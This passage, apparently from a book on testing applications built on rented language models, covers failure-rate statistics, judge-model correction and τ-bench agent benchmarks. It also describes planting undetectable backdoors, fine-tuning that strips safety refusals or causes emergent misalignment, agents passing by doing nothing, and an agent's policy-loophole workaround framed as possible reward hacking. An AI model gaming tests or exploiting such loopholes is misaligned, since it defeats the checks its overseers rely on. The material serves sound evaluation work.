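Suppose the builder of the refund assistant fixes the day-31 fault, runs 300 new tests and sees no failures. The assistant could still fail in use, but the builder can use simple arithmetic to put a limit on how often, without seeing inside the model.

### Three hundred clean tests

Let *p* be the assistant's failure rate, the probability that it gets a randomly chosen conversation wrong. It gets one conversation right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent conversations right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the failure rate is 1 per cent, the probability of 300 clean tests is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. If it is 2 per cent, the probability is about 0.2 per cent. So 300 clean tests are good evidence against failure rates above 1 per cent and weaker evidence against lower ones.

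The general rule comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. The 95 per cent means that, whatever the true rate is, a limit calculated this way will be too low at most one time in twenty.

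If the shop has 10,000 conversations a day, a failure rate of 1 per cent means 100 failures a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies volume by failure rate, but describes the result as a first approximation that depends on what testers count as a failure. The refund assistant might have no faults left, but the builder would need about 30,000 clean tests to bring the limit down to one failure a day. A single failure among the original 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

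Kaur (2026), who works for the security company APIsec, argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that small tests are still worth running. Kaur measures evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is about 14 times as probable at a failure rate of 0.5 per cent as at 1 per cent, so it distinguishes those rates well. But it is only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05 per cent as at 0.1 per cent. A test of that size can therefore support a claim about common failures but is nearly worthless for rare ones.

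### How the assumptions break

The limit of 3/*n* holds only if the test cases are independent, the builder samples them from the same distribution as real conversations, and the application stays the same.

Test cases are often not independent, because people write them in batches. The builder might write 30 requests and have a language model reword each one ten ways. If all ten versions of a request always pass or fail together, the builder has in effect run 30 tests instead of 300, and the limit is about 10 per cent. Usually the effective number of tests is between 30 and 300. To estimate it, statisticians divide the number of tests by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each family of similar tests and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a family agree. With families of ten and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 tests are equivalent to about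 158 independent ones and the limit rises to roughly 1.9 per cent. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation.

Whether test results are treated as independent can make a large difference in practice. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports that testers reran, under restrictions, programs that AI coding agents had written, and none lost its passing verdict. For one group of programs, the upper limit on the rate of lost verdicts is 4.95 per cent if every program counts as independent. But those programs came from only 25 tasks, and if only the tasks are independent, the limit is 11.29 per cent of tasks. Evaluators often seem to be careless about this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors, the usual measure of chance variation, that are 40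 to 60 per cent too small.

What the tester counts also matters. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of bad ones. A user receives one response to a prompt, and nobody can calculate the rate of bad responses from the published figures.

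It is harder to make tests resemble real use. The refund tests in the previous section deliberately included boundary cases and hostile messages because those are good at exposing faults. The failure rate on these tests could therefore be far above or below the rate among the shop's customers. The US standards agency NIST, in its report AI 800-3 (2026), similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Some difference from ordinary use is expected because those sets imitate attackers, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

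A builder who wants to measure how the application behaves in ordinary use should draw tests at random from real conversations. Before launch there are none, but old emails to the shop's staff are a reasonable substitute, though people may write differently to a machine.

Test results support claims about an application's later behavior only if the application stays the same. The provider may change the model after the tests, and the builder's own repairs also change the application. If the builder fixes each failure and reruns the same 300 tests until they all pass, the final result mostly shows that the repairs worked on those 300 cases. The builder must run new tests to set a new limit on the failure rate.

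Builders are also tempted to keep testing until the results look good and then stop, which can invalidate a limit calculated for a fixed number of tests. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a stopping rule that avoids this problem. After every test, the method updates an upper limit on the probability that the next input will reveal a new kind of failure. With high probability, the true value never exceeds any of these limits, so the tester can safely stop once the limit falls below a chosen threshold. The guarantee applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs.

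### Succeeding every time

Suppose the refund assistant correctly refunds the £40 kettle on day 10 in six out of eight attempts. Its per-attempt success rate is 0.75, but a shop that gets this request every day needs to know how likely the assistant is to get it right every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure for this, called pass^k, in *τ-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. It is the probability that an application succeeds at the same task in all of *k* attempts, averaged over tasks.

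To estimate the chance that *k* attempts at a task all succeed, the tester runs the task *n* times, counts the *c* successes, and computes C(*c*,*k*)/C(*n*,*k*), where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For the kettle, *n* is 8 and *c* is 6. If *k* is 4, there are 70 ways to pick four of the eight attempts, and 15 of them contain only successes. The estimate is 15/70, or about 0.21, compared with 0.75 for a single attempt.

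Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives 0.32 instead. That would be right if 0.75 were the exact success rate, but it is an estimate from eight attempts, and raising an uncertain estimate to a power gives too high an answer on average. The formula that Yao and colleagues use removes this bias, but the result is still uncertain, since a seventh success would have raised it from 0.21 to 0.50. To reduce that uncertainty, the tester needs many tasks, more attempts at each, or both.

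The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the kettle with *k* = 4 it is 1, because only two attempts failed and any four must include a success. The measure suits writing code, where a programmer can throw away the versions that don't run, but a customer who is wrongly refused a refund can't pick a better attempt. Researchers still use pass^k for such agents, for instance in *CAST* (2026), a paper about training them.

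Two applications with the same average success rate can differ in pass^k. Suppose one succeeds 75 per cent of the time at every task, while the other always succeeds at half its tasks and succeeds 50 per cent of the time at the rest. Both average 75 per cent, but with *k* = 4, the first scores 0.32 and the second 0.53. The second is also easier to repair, because its failures all come from particular tasks that the builder can investigate.

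### Correcting for a judge model's errors

So far the figures assume that the tester can recognise a failure. When a judge model does the grading, its own mistakes distort the rate, and the builder can correct for them by measuring two properties of the judge on replies that people have also graded. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. The judge flags some real failures and some good replies, so

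observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true failure rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. The 2025 paper's formula is for the share of correct answers, so its sensitivity is the specificity here, and vice versa.

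Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent flags 8 per cent of the refund assistant's replies. The true failure rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.75, or 4 per cent. In 1,000 replies, the judge flags 32 of the 40 real failures and 48 of the 960 good replies. Three in five flags are therefore false, although the judge classifies about 94 per cent of the replies correctly. With this judge, the share of replies flagged is higher than the true failure rate when that rate is below 20 per cent, and lower when it is above.

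The corrected figure is less exact than it looks. If the builder measured the judge on 100 known failures and 100 known good replies, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of zero to about 9 per cent. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most of the replies are good and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. Grading 1,000 known good replies instead of 100 would narrow the interval to roughly 1 to 7 per cent, while collecting more failures would barely help. Lee and colleagues propose using a small pilot sample to decide how many examples of each kind people should grade.

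The correction is less reliable when the judge is weak, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. That quantity is 0.75 in the example, but for a judge barely better than guessing it might be 0.1, and an error of one percentage point in the numerator would then become an error of ten points in the corrected score. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the quantity can also change with the model whose answers the judge is grading. For one judge on biology questions, it was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. When Fiedler used a single set of measurements to correct both models' scores, the corrected scores in one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A builder who changes models should therefore measure the judge again before using it to decide whether the new version is better.

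A test run with no confirmed failures is weaker evidence when the judge misses some failures. If the judge catches 80 per cent of failures, and people check everything it flags in 300 tests and find no real failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

### A person who searches for the failure

A failure rate averaged over ordinary conversations doesn't show how often a thief could make the assistant fail, because a thief can choose unusual requests. Suppose that out of 1,000 possible requests, 999 never make the refund assistant fail, and one makes it pay out wrongly 90 per cent of the time. Averaged over all 1,000, the failure rate is 0.09 per cent, but a thief who finds the one that works will succeed nine times out of ten. If the thief posts it on a forum, more people will use it and the average will soon rise.

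The thief can succeed with a less reliable request. A message that works only 1 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of working at least once in 300 tries. The calculation is the same as for the clean tests, so a thief with 300 attempts is very likely to succeed at least once at the failure rate that 300 clean tests barely rule out.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small sample of queries to try to predict how likely the worst query in a larger set would be to draw out a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They estimated this probability for each query in the sample, measured how the ten highest probabilities rose with the number of queries, and extended the trend to as many as 90,000 queries. Their forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability 72 per cent of the time,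 and too low 34 per cent of the time.

That helps someone decide whether a rare failure will appear once millions of people use a system. It doesn't cover a determined attacker, because Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers draw their queries from the same pool as the testers and don't learn from each reply. In most of their experiments, they also read the probabilities directly from the model. Builders who can't do this with a rented model would have to sample many replies to each query, which costs far more.

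The other approach is to search actively for faults. Kaur counts a whole adaptive attack as one trial, even if it takes a hundred messages, because each message depends on the last reply. A tester who reports a failed attack of that length as 100 clean tests greatly overstates the evidence. But one good attack can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's example, with invented rates, an attack procedure finds a fault in 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, that result is nine times as probable for an acceptable system as for an unsafe one. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a failure, to give equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

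Builders can test how good their attackers are by giving them a version of the application with a fault the builders already know about. Kaur says few laboratories report how often their attackers find such faults. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether an attack failed because the application is strong or because the attacker is weak.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Even a very good searcher will fail if someone has hidden the failing input well enough. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical test can find certain backdoors if some standard cryptographic assumptions are true.

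In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to decide which loans to approve. The bank checks the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. The company then secretly charges applicants to tell them how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves their loans.

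One way to build this uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The dishonest company adds a signature check to the classifier, which reads one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the added code approves the loan. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier treats them as it did before. Any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original must contain a valid signature, so a tester who could find such an input could also forge signatures.

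This construction works for any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do, but nobody has proved it. The result covers testers who can only send inputs and see outputs, like a builder using a closed model. Someone who can read the code might notice the signature check.

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has all the weights and the training data. They did this for a simple network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features. The dishonest company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the program starts from. Telling these apart from honest random numbers would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many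 dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. A similar construction works for another one-hidden-layer network under a different assumption. Unlike the signature backdoor, the random-features backdoor is triggered by the same change to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can copy the trigger.

Large language models have many layers, and their developers train them by different methods. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in such a network could resist full inspection, and whether any backdoor could resist both inspection and copying. Their theorems are also about classifiers, so they don't directly cover a model that writes text. The signature trick would probably carry over, since a provider running a closed model on its own computers could put the signature check in ordinary code in front of the model. This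 is not evidence that any provider has done so.

Fine-tuning may not damage a hidden backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent, the usual method of further training, leaves it unchanged.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues later proved a more hopeful result in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). In some cases, a user with only query access can remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none.

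This is an old idea in computer science. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of pairs, and you need 20 + 30. You pick a random number, say 7, ask for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then ask the program to add the two results. Somebody who had corrupted the answer to 20 + 30 would gain nothing, because you almost certainly never ask that question. Any of the three answers may still be wrong by chance, so you repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common total.

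This works because addition has a known structure, which lets you recover the answer to one question from the answers to random others. The 2024 paper extends the method to tasks where the true answers come close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a yes-or-no rule with a suitably simple structure, such as a short decision tree. A rule for whether to refund a kettle, given its price, the date and a receipt, is probably of this kind, but a builder can write that rule as ordinary code and avoid having to test a model. People rent language models for tasks like writing a good reply to an angry customer, and it is hard to see what the equivalent structure would be there.

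A simpler defence, already analysed in the 2022 paper, is to add random noise to each input and average the outputs. This can remove a backdoor whose trigger is a small change. But a dishonest trainer who knows how much noise to expect can use a bigger trigger, or corrupt the model's answers for everything close to a chosen input. The method in the 2024 paper avoids this by asking questions that each look ordinary. To defeat it, the trainer would have to corrupt so many ordinary answers that the model would fail a basic accuracy check. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They also describe work by Christiano and colleagues from the same year in which, under different assumptions, defence is possible for some kinds of function and impossible for others.

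### The same behaviour for different purposes

A backdoored model differs from a clean one on some inputs, even if nobody can find them. But two applications can behave identically on every input while their builders have opposite aims. Suppose a shop's assistant tells customers they have 14 days to return goods when the real limit is 30. One builder forgot to delete an old policy document. Another left it in deliberately, so that customers who believe the assistant won't ask for refunds after day 14. Both assistants give the same answers to every possible question, so a tester can't learn which builder is honest from the outputs, however many tests they run. In Kaur's terms, every test result has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it is equally probable under both explanations, and so it isn't evidence for either.

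Behaviour that honest mistakes almost never produce can still reveal a purpose. A supposed bank help desk that asks for passwords and sends them to a stranger needs little further investigation. Purpose is harder to infer when the behaviour has a plausible innocent cause, as much of what goes wrong in ordinary applications does.

Instead of judging from single outputs, investigators can look for patterns across many cases, read the design records and ask who profits. All of these can help, but some help much more than others.

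Suppose an investigator finds 20 wrong refund decisions, 19 of them in the shop's favour. If each mistake were independent and equally likely to go either way, 19 or more would favour the shop only about once in 50,000 times. But one outdated document could cause all 19, so they shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence, just as ten rewordings of a request shouldn't be counted as ten tests. A pattern is stronger evidence of intent when no single innocent fault would produce it. If the assistant misstated the refund limit to ordinary customers but got it right for anyone writing from a consumer regulator's email address, it would be hard to believe that this was an accident.

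Profit alone is weak evidence of intent, because the shop gains from a wrongly refused refund whether or not it planned the refusal. Profit is stronger evidence when an accident wouldn't explain who receives the money. The 2024 paper gives the example of a contractor who builds a model for a tax authority to screen returns, then charges tax evaders for advice on how to write their addresses so that the model passes their returns. An accidental flaw might let the same returns through, but it wouldn't cause the evaders to pay the contractor. The best evidence would be in bank statements, which no test of the model can reveal.

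Design records can be the most informative, since they may show what somebody wanted before anything went wrong. A system prompt that tells the assistant to mention 14 days unless the customer seems likely to complain is very hard to explain innocently. A change history might show that someone deleted the old document in March and that a manager had it restored in April. Missing records are less informative, because careless companies lose them and dishonest ones may never write anything down. The builder's records also don't cover what the provider did. In the random-features backdoor, the training program and data would be genuine, so an investigator would need to know where the random numbers came from.

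An example with invented numbers shows how much the kind of evidence matters. Suppose one in 100 shops with this fault is cheating on purpose, so the odds of deceit are 1 to 99. Asking the assistant another thousand questions, however carefully chosen, would leave those odds unchanged. If profit is twice as likely to be found in cases of deceit as in honest ones, finding it raises the odds to 2 to 99, or about 2 per cent. If a written instruction to mislead customers is 500 times as likely to be found in cases of deceit, finding one raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 500 to 99, or about 83 per cent.

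## Experiments on whether applications follow their builders' rules

Testing one refund assistant shows little about how well such applications follow rules in general. To study that, researchers invent companies, write the rules themselves and check what a model does to the companies' records. The best-known tests of this kind are τ-bench and its successors, which come largely from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents for other businesses. Yao and colleagues published τ-bench in 2024, along with the pass^k measure.

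### An invented airline and an invented customer

The original τ-bench has two companies, an online shop and an airline. Each task runs as follows:

1. The agent, a language model with tools, receives the company's policy as its system prompt. Its tools let it read and change the company's database.
2. A second language model plays the customer. It has private instructions about what the customer wants, which the agent never sees.
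3. The two exchange messages until the conversation ends. The agent looks up records, and it may change some of them.
4. A program compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. For some tasks it also checks that the agent's replies contain a required piece of information.

In one airline task, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day, or to cancel and rebook if a change is impossible. She has a basic economy ticket, which the policy lets the agent cancel within 24 hours of booking but never modify. She booked at 6 p.m. yesterday and it is now 3 p.m., 21 hours later, so the agent should cancel the reservation and make a new one. The agent fails the task if it changes the flight directly, which breaks the policy, or refuses help that the policy allows.

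Grading by the final database avoids most of the oracle problem, because the old reservation is either cancelled or it isn't.

The 2024 results were poor. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed about 61 per cent of the shop's tasks and 35 per cent of the airline's at a single attempt. It succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25 per cent of the shop's tasks. So an agent that got most requests right one day would have handled many of them differently on another.

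### Customers with tools, and messier companies

The customers in the original τ-bench can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a phone company whose customers also have tools, for example to restart the phone or turn off airplane mode. The agent can't operate the phone, so it has to talk the customer through the repair.

GPT-4.1 completed 74 per cent of the shop's tasks and 56 per cent of the airline's, but only 34 per cent of the phone company's. To find out why, Barres and colleagues removed the customer and let the agent control the phone as well. The success rate rose by about 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for another OpenAI model, o4-mini. Much of the difficulty therefore came from guiding another person, which a builder would miss by testing only the agent's use of its tools.

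Sierra released a third version in March 2026. Its new banking tests replace the short policy with 698 documents, and the agent has to find the relevant rules before it can follow them. According to Sierra's announcement of *τ³-Bench* (2026), the best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25 per cent of these tasks. It completed only 40 per cent even when given exactly the right documents, so search was not the main problem. The release also added telephone calls with background noise and interruptions. Voice agents completed 26 to 38 per cent of tasks on these calls, compared with 31 to 51 per cent on clean audio.

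On the three older companies, current models do far better. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, translated the tests into Japanese, with Japanese names, addresses and prices, and also ran some models on the English originals. These are some of their scores, as the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three attempts:

| Model | Language | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
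| Claude Fable 5 | Japanese | 90.7 | 84.5 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Japanese | 84.7 | 83.0 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | English | 87.3 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Japanese | 89.3 | 81.6 | 98.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | English | 87.3 | 80.7 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | English | 86.7 | 88.9 | 98.5 |

Results in the two languages aren't strictly comparable, because Yano and colleagues repaired faulty tasks only in the Japanese version. Still, the phone company's tests have gone from the hardest of the three to nearly solved in little more than a year. Stanford's AIMS database lists τ²-bench as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well.

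These are averages over single attempts, so they are little help in judging consistency. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.7 per cent on the airline tasks, but the share it would pass on all eight of eight attempts could be anywhere from about 46 to about 91 per cent, depending on how its failures are spread over the tasks. The 2024 paper's most worrying result was the drop over eight attempts, and the newer averages can't show how much of that drop remains.

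### Faults in the answer key

Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the benchmark. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details. Others pass an agent only if it cancels flights that the policy forbids it to cancel. The best accuracy on the leaderboard is 58.8 per cent over all 50 tasks and 83.1 per cent over the 26 without known faults.

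Sierra has since corrected many tasks, using audits and fixes from outsiders including Amazon and Anthropic, but Yano and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of the airline and shop tasks they started from were still invalid. In one kind of invalid task, the customer owns several payment cards and has no instruction about which to use, so the agent has to pick one and can match the answer key only by luck.

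Yano and colleagues also found that the scoring program mistakenly treated empty replies and garbled tool calls as technical breakdowns, retried them up to three times, and left out the attempts that kept failing. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, ended half of its 150 airline attempts with an empty reply but scored 93.3 per cent, more than any of the large models tested the same way. Counting those attempts as failures reduced its score to 28.7 per cent.

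The simulated customers make mistakes too. Barres and colleagues had people read conversations from τ²-bench and found customer errors in 47 per cent of the airline conversations, 40 per cent of the shop conversations and 16 per cent of the phone company conversations. Most errors were harmless, but they made the task impossible in 13, 12 and 6 per cent of conversations respectively. With that customer model, even a faultless airline agent would probably have failed about one conversation in eight. The phone company's customers were more reliable because their tools and the state of the phone limited what they could do.

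Builders who write their own simulated customers will run into the same faults. The only remedy I would trust is to have someone read the failed conversations before blaming the model.

### An agent that does nothing

A high score can also be misleading. In many airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. If such a task also doesn't require particular text in the reply, an agent can pass by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent ending every conversation immediately passed 38 per cent of the original airline tasks and 6 per cent of the shop tasks.

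The do-nothing agent's 38 per cent beats the 35 per cent that GPT-4o scored on the airline tasks in 2024. Because the agent does the same thing every time, its score stays at 38 per cent however many attempts pass^k requires. Another useless agent, which replied to everyone with all the data it had, passed 40 per cent of the airline tasks and 9.6 per cent of the shop tasks. In a real company this would be a serious data leak, but the grading program checked only whether the required text was somewhere in the reply.

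The refund tests described earlier have the same weakness. If the builder checked only the payments, an assistant that never paid anyone would pass eight of the 13 tests, counting each boundary case separately. The builder can guard against this by first running the tests on an assistant that does nothing, and by reporting the cases that require a refund separately from those that don't. In the phone company's tests, Barres and colleagues built each task by breaking something and confirmed that it stayed broken until every step of the repair was complete, so an agent that does nothing should fail.

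Even with a better answer key, the final database doesn't show much of what an agent did. An agent could mistakenly look up a stranger's bookings, promise compensation that doesn't exist, or insult the customer, and still leave the correct records behind. The original grading catches these failures only if the task happens to check for them.

The grading does catch wrong changes to the records, which are often the most serious mistakes. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separated the steps that change something from those that only read. On the airline tasks, each additional wrong step of the first kind cut the odds of success by up to 92 per cent. For an agent with an 80 per cent chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1, one such step could reduce the chance to about 24 per cent. The effect is partly a result of grading by the state of the database, but it is still a good reason to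 put extra checks in front of the refund tool before adding any to the lookup tool.

### The cabin upgrade

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes one of the airline tasks, in which the benchmark marked an agent as failing even though it may have followed the rules. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later. Under the policy, the agent cannot modify basic economy flights, and the answer key requires a refusal.

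Claude Opus 4.5 found another sentence in the policy: "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". It reasoned that the customer could pay to upgrade to ordinary economy, and that the agent could then change the flights because the ticket would no longer be basic economy. The final database didn't match the expected one, so the program marked the task as failed.

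Anthropic's launch post presents this as an insightful and legitimate solution, but adds that in other contexts, finding a clever way around intended constraints could count as reward hacking, where a model meets a goal as literally stated but in a way nobody wanted. However, *System Card: Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), the longer technical document Anthropic published with the model, describes the result as one the policy was designed to prevent, and mentions that the agent could move the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards.

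Whether the agent later downgrades the ticket matters more than how clever the workaround is. An airline presumably sells inflexible tickets cheaply so that people who want flexibility will pay more. A customer who upgrades and stays upgraded has paid more, so the airline may not object. If the agent then downgrades the ticket and refunds the difference, it still follows the rule's wording, but the customer gets the flexibility for nothing and the rule no longer serves its purpose.

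The wording alone can't show what the builder intended, but the answer key isn't obviously right either. Its writers may have wanted to forbid the upgrade route, or may not have thought of it. At a real airline, someone could describe the route to the manager and ask whether to add it to the staff handbook or close it. That isn't possible with τ²-bench because its airline is invented.

Asking another model doesn't help much. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5*, put the question to several models. Opus's answer described the decision as tough but leaned towards helping the customer, while the answers from Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 favoured the airline. The comparison was informal, but it suggests that a builder who used a model to judge such cases could get the opposite verdict by switching models.

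Other loopholes are easier to judge. Suppose a shop allows refunds within 30 days and exchanges at any time, and a customer brings its refund assistant a kettle on day 45. The assistant exchanges the kettle for an identical one, which comes with a new receipt, and then refunds the new one. The rules don't forbid this, but no shop with such a limit would want it, and the manager wouldn't want an assistant that did this to pass its tests.

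When a model takes an unexpected route, it is practical for the builder to ask whether the policy should allow it before treating it as a fault in the model. If the manager likes the route, the test's answer key was wrong. Otherwise, the policy needs a sentence ruling it out, and the test suite needs a case that covers it.

### Finding out what the company wants

In τ-bench, the policy is already written. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier step, in which AI systems had to build a customer-service agent from the kind of material a company really keeps, such as handbooks, old support conversations, spreadsheets and recordings. In some tasks, some of the requirements were missing from this material, and the system had to ask a simulated client for them.

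The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, built agents that passed 23.9 per cent of the final tests, while a reference version by human experts passed 82.2 per cent. Some tasks also imposed tight budgets or involved connecting to faulty software, so misunderstanding the client doesn't explain the whole gap. But Shi and colleagues found that the systems searched the records by keyword instead of reading them, and asked the client almost nothing.

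The systems could write their own tests before handing over the finished agent, but a system that had missed a rule also wrote no test for it. Human builders can make the same mistake, and their application then passes verification but fails validation.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

In all these experiments, the model is given the rules as text, without any training beyond what its provider did. Builders who fine-tune a model change the model itself, which can affect its behavior well beyond the subject of the training examples.

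Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested this on models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2. Both had safety training that made them refuse most harmful requests. The experiments compared three kinds of training data:

- openly harmful examples, in which the reply complies with a dangerous request
- examples that contain nothing harmful but give the model a new identity, as an assistant that always obeys its user
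- ordinary, harmless examples of the kind that people use to make a model more helpful

Training on ten harmful examples was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. The identity examples also undid much of the safety training, and a provider that screens customers' training data for dangerous content would not catch them, because they contain none. The harmless data also weakened the refusals, but less.

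The last result concerns honest builders. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its refund assistant on 2,000 friendly emails from its best staff. The emails contain nothing dangerous, but they almost never refuse a customer's request. The assistant may learn their tone and also become more willing to comply with requests unrelated to kettles. The 2023 experiments don't show how large this effect would be in a current model, and providers have had three years to work on it, so the builder would have to measure it.

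### Training on insecure code

Testers know to look for weaker refusals, but fine-tuning can also cause faults they may not expect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on programming examples in which the replies contained security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

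The effect was intermittent, and the same model could answer one question normally and the next one viciously. To find the cause, Betley and colleagues trained other copies on different data:

| Training examples | Code in the replies | Harmful answers on other subjects? |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for ordinary programming help | Insecure | Yes |
| User asks for insecure code for teaching purposes | Insecure | No |
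| User asks for ordinary programming help | Secure | No |

The important comparison is between the top two rows. The model learned to produce insecure code in both, so the flaws in the code can't be the whole explanation. The requests also differed. Giving a flawed program to a security teacher who asked for one is helpful, but giving it without warning to someone who wanted a working program is a kind of sabotage. Training plausibly strengthened whatever in the model produces harmful behaviour in general, because the examples had harmful behaviour in common.

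*Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours a simpler explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. That would connect the result with the one from 2023. But Betley and colleagues also compared their models with others trained to accept harmful requests, and the two groups behaved differently. A model that has only lost its refusals should give harmful answers only when asked for them, but Betley and colleagues' models gave them to people who had not asked for anything harmful. Erosion may still explain part of the result.

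In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with narrow training sets other than code, including bad medical advice. This is more relevant to a builder than insecure code, since a company's old customer emails may well include wrong or misleading advice that nobody has removed. Someone could also use such data deliberately, but malicious behavior after fine-tuning is not in itself evidence that the builder intended it.

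### Testing subjects that the change should not affect

After fine-tuning, the refund assistant could pass every refund test and still give dreadful advice to a customer who mentions in passing that they have stopped taking their medication. Besides rerunning the refund tests, the builder therefore needs to test the assistant on subjects that the training was never meant to affect, such as health, money, requests for other people's data and messages from someone in distress.

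These tests should run on the finished application, with its system prompt and filters in place, because that is what customers will use. Running the same questions on the version from before the fine-tuning shows which faults are new. The harmful answers in Betley and colleagues' experiments appeared only some of the time, so a few harmless answers prove little. If 2 per cent of the assistant's answers on other subjects were harmful, 50 answers in a row would still all be harmless about a third of the time.

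The teaching control also suggests that if a builder needs bad replies in the training data, perhaps to train a filter that recognises them, each example should make clear why the bad reply is there. That context prevented the wider damage in the experiment, but it may not do so for other models or kinds of data, so the builder should still run the unrelated tests.

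## Experiments with planted flaws and harmful builders

A builder who means no harm could cause the kind of damage seen in the fine-tuning experiments. Other experiments start with somebody who does mean harm. In an application built on a rented model, that person can be a supplier who plants a flaw in something the builder buys, the builder, or an outsider who attacks a well-meant application. For the refund assistant, the three cases might look like this:

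| Who means harm | Example | What the builder's own tests would show |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The model praises one brand of kettle, but only to customers who say they are about to buy one | Nothing, unless a test happens to meet the condition |
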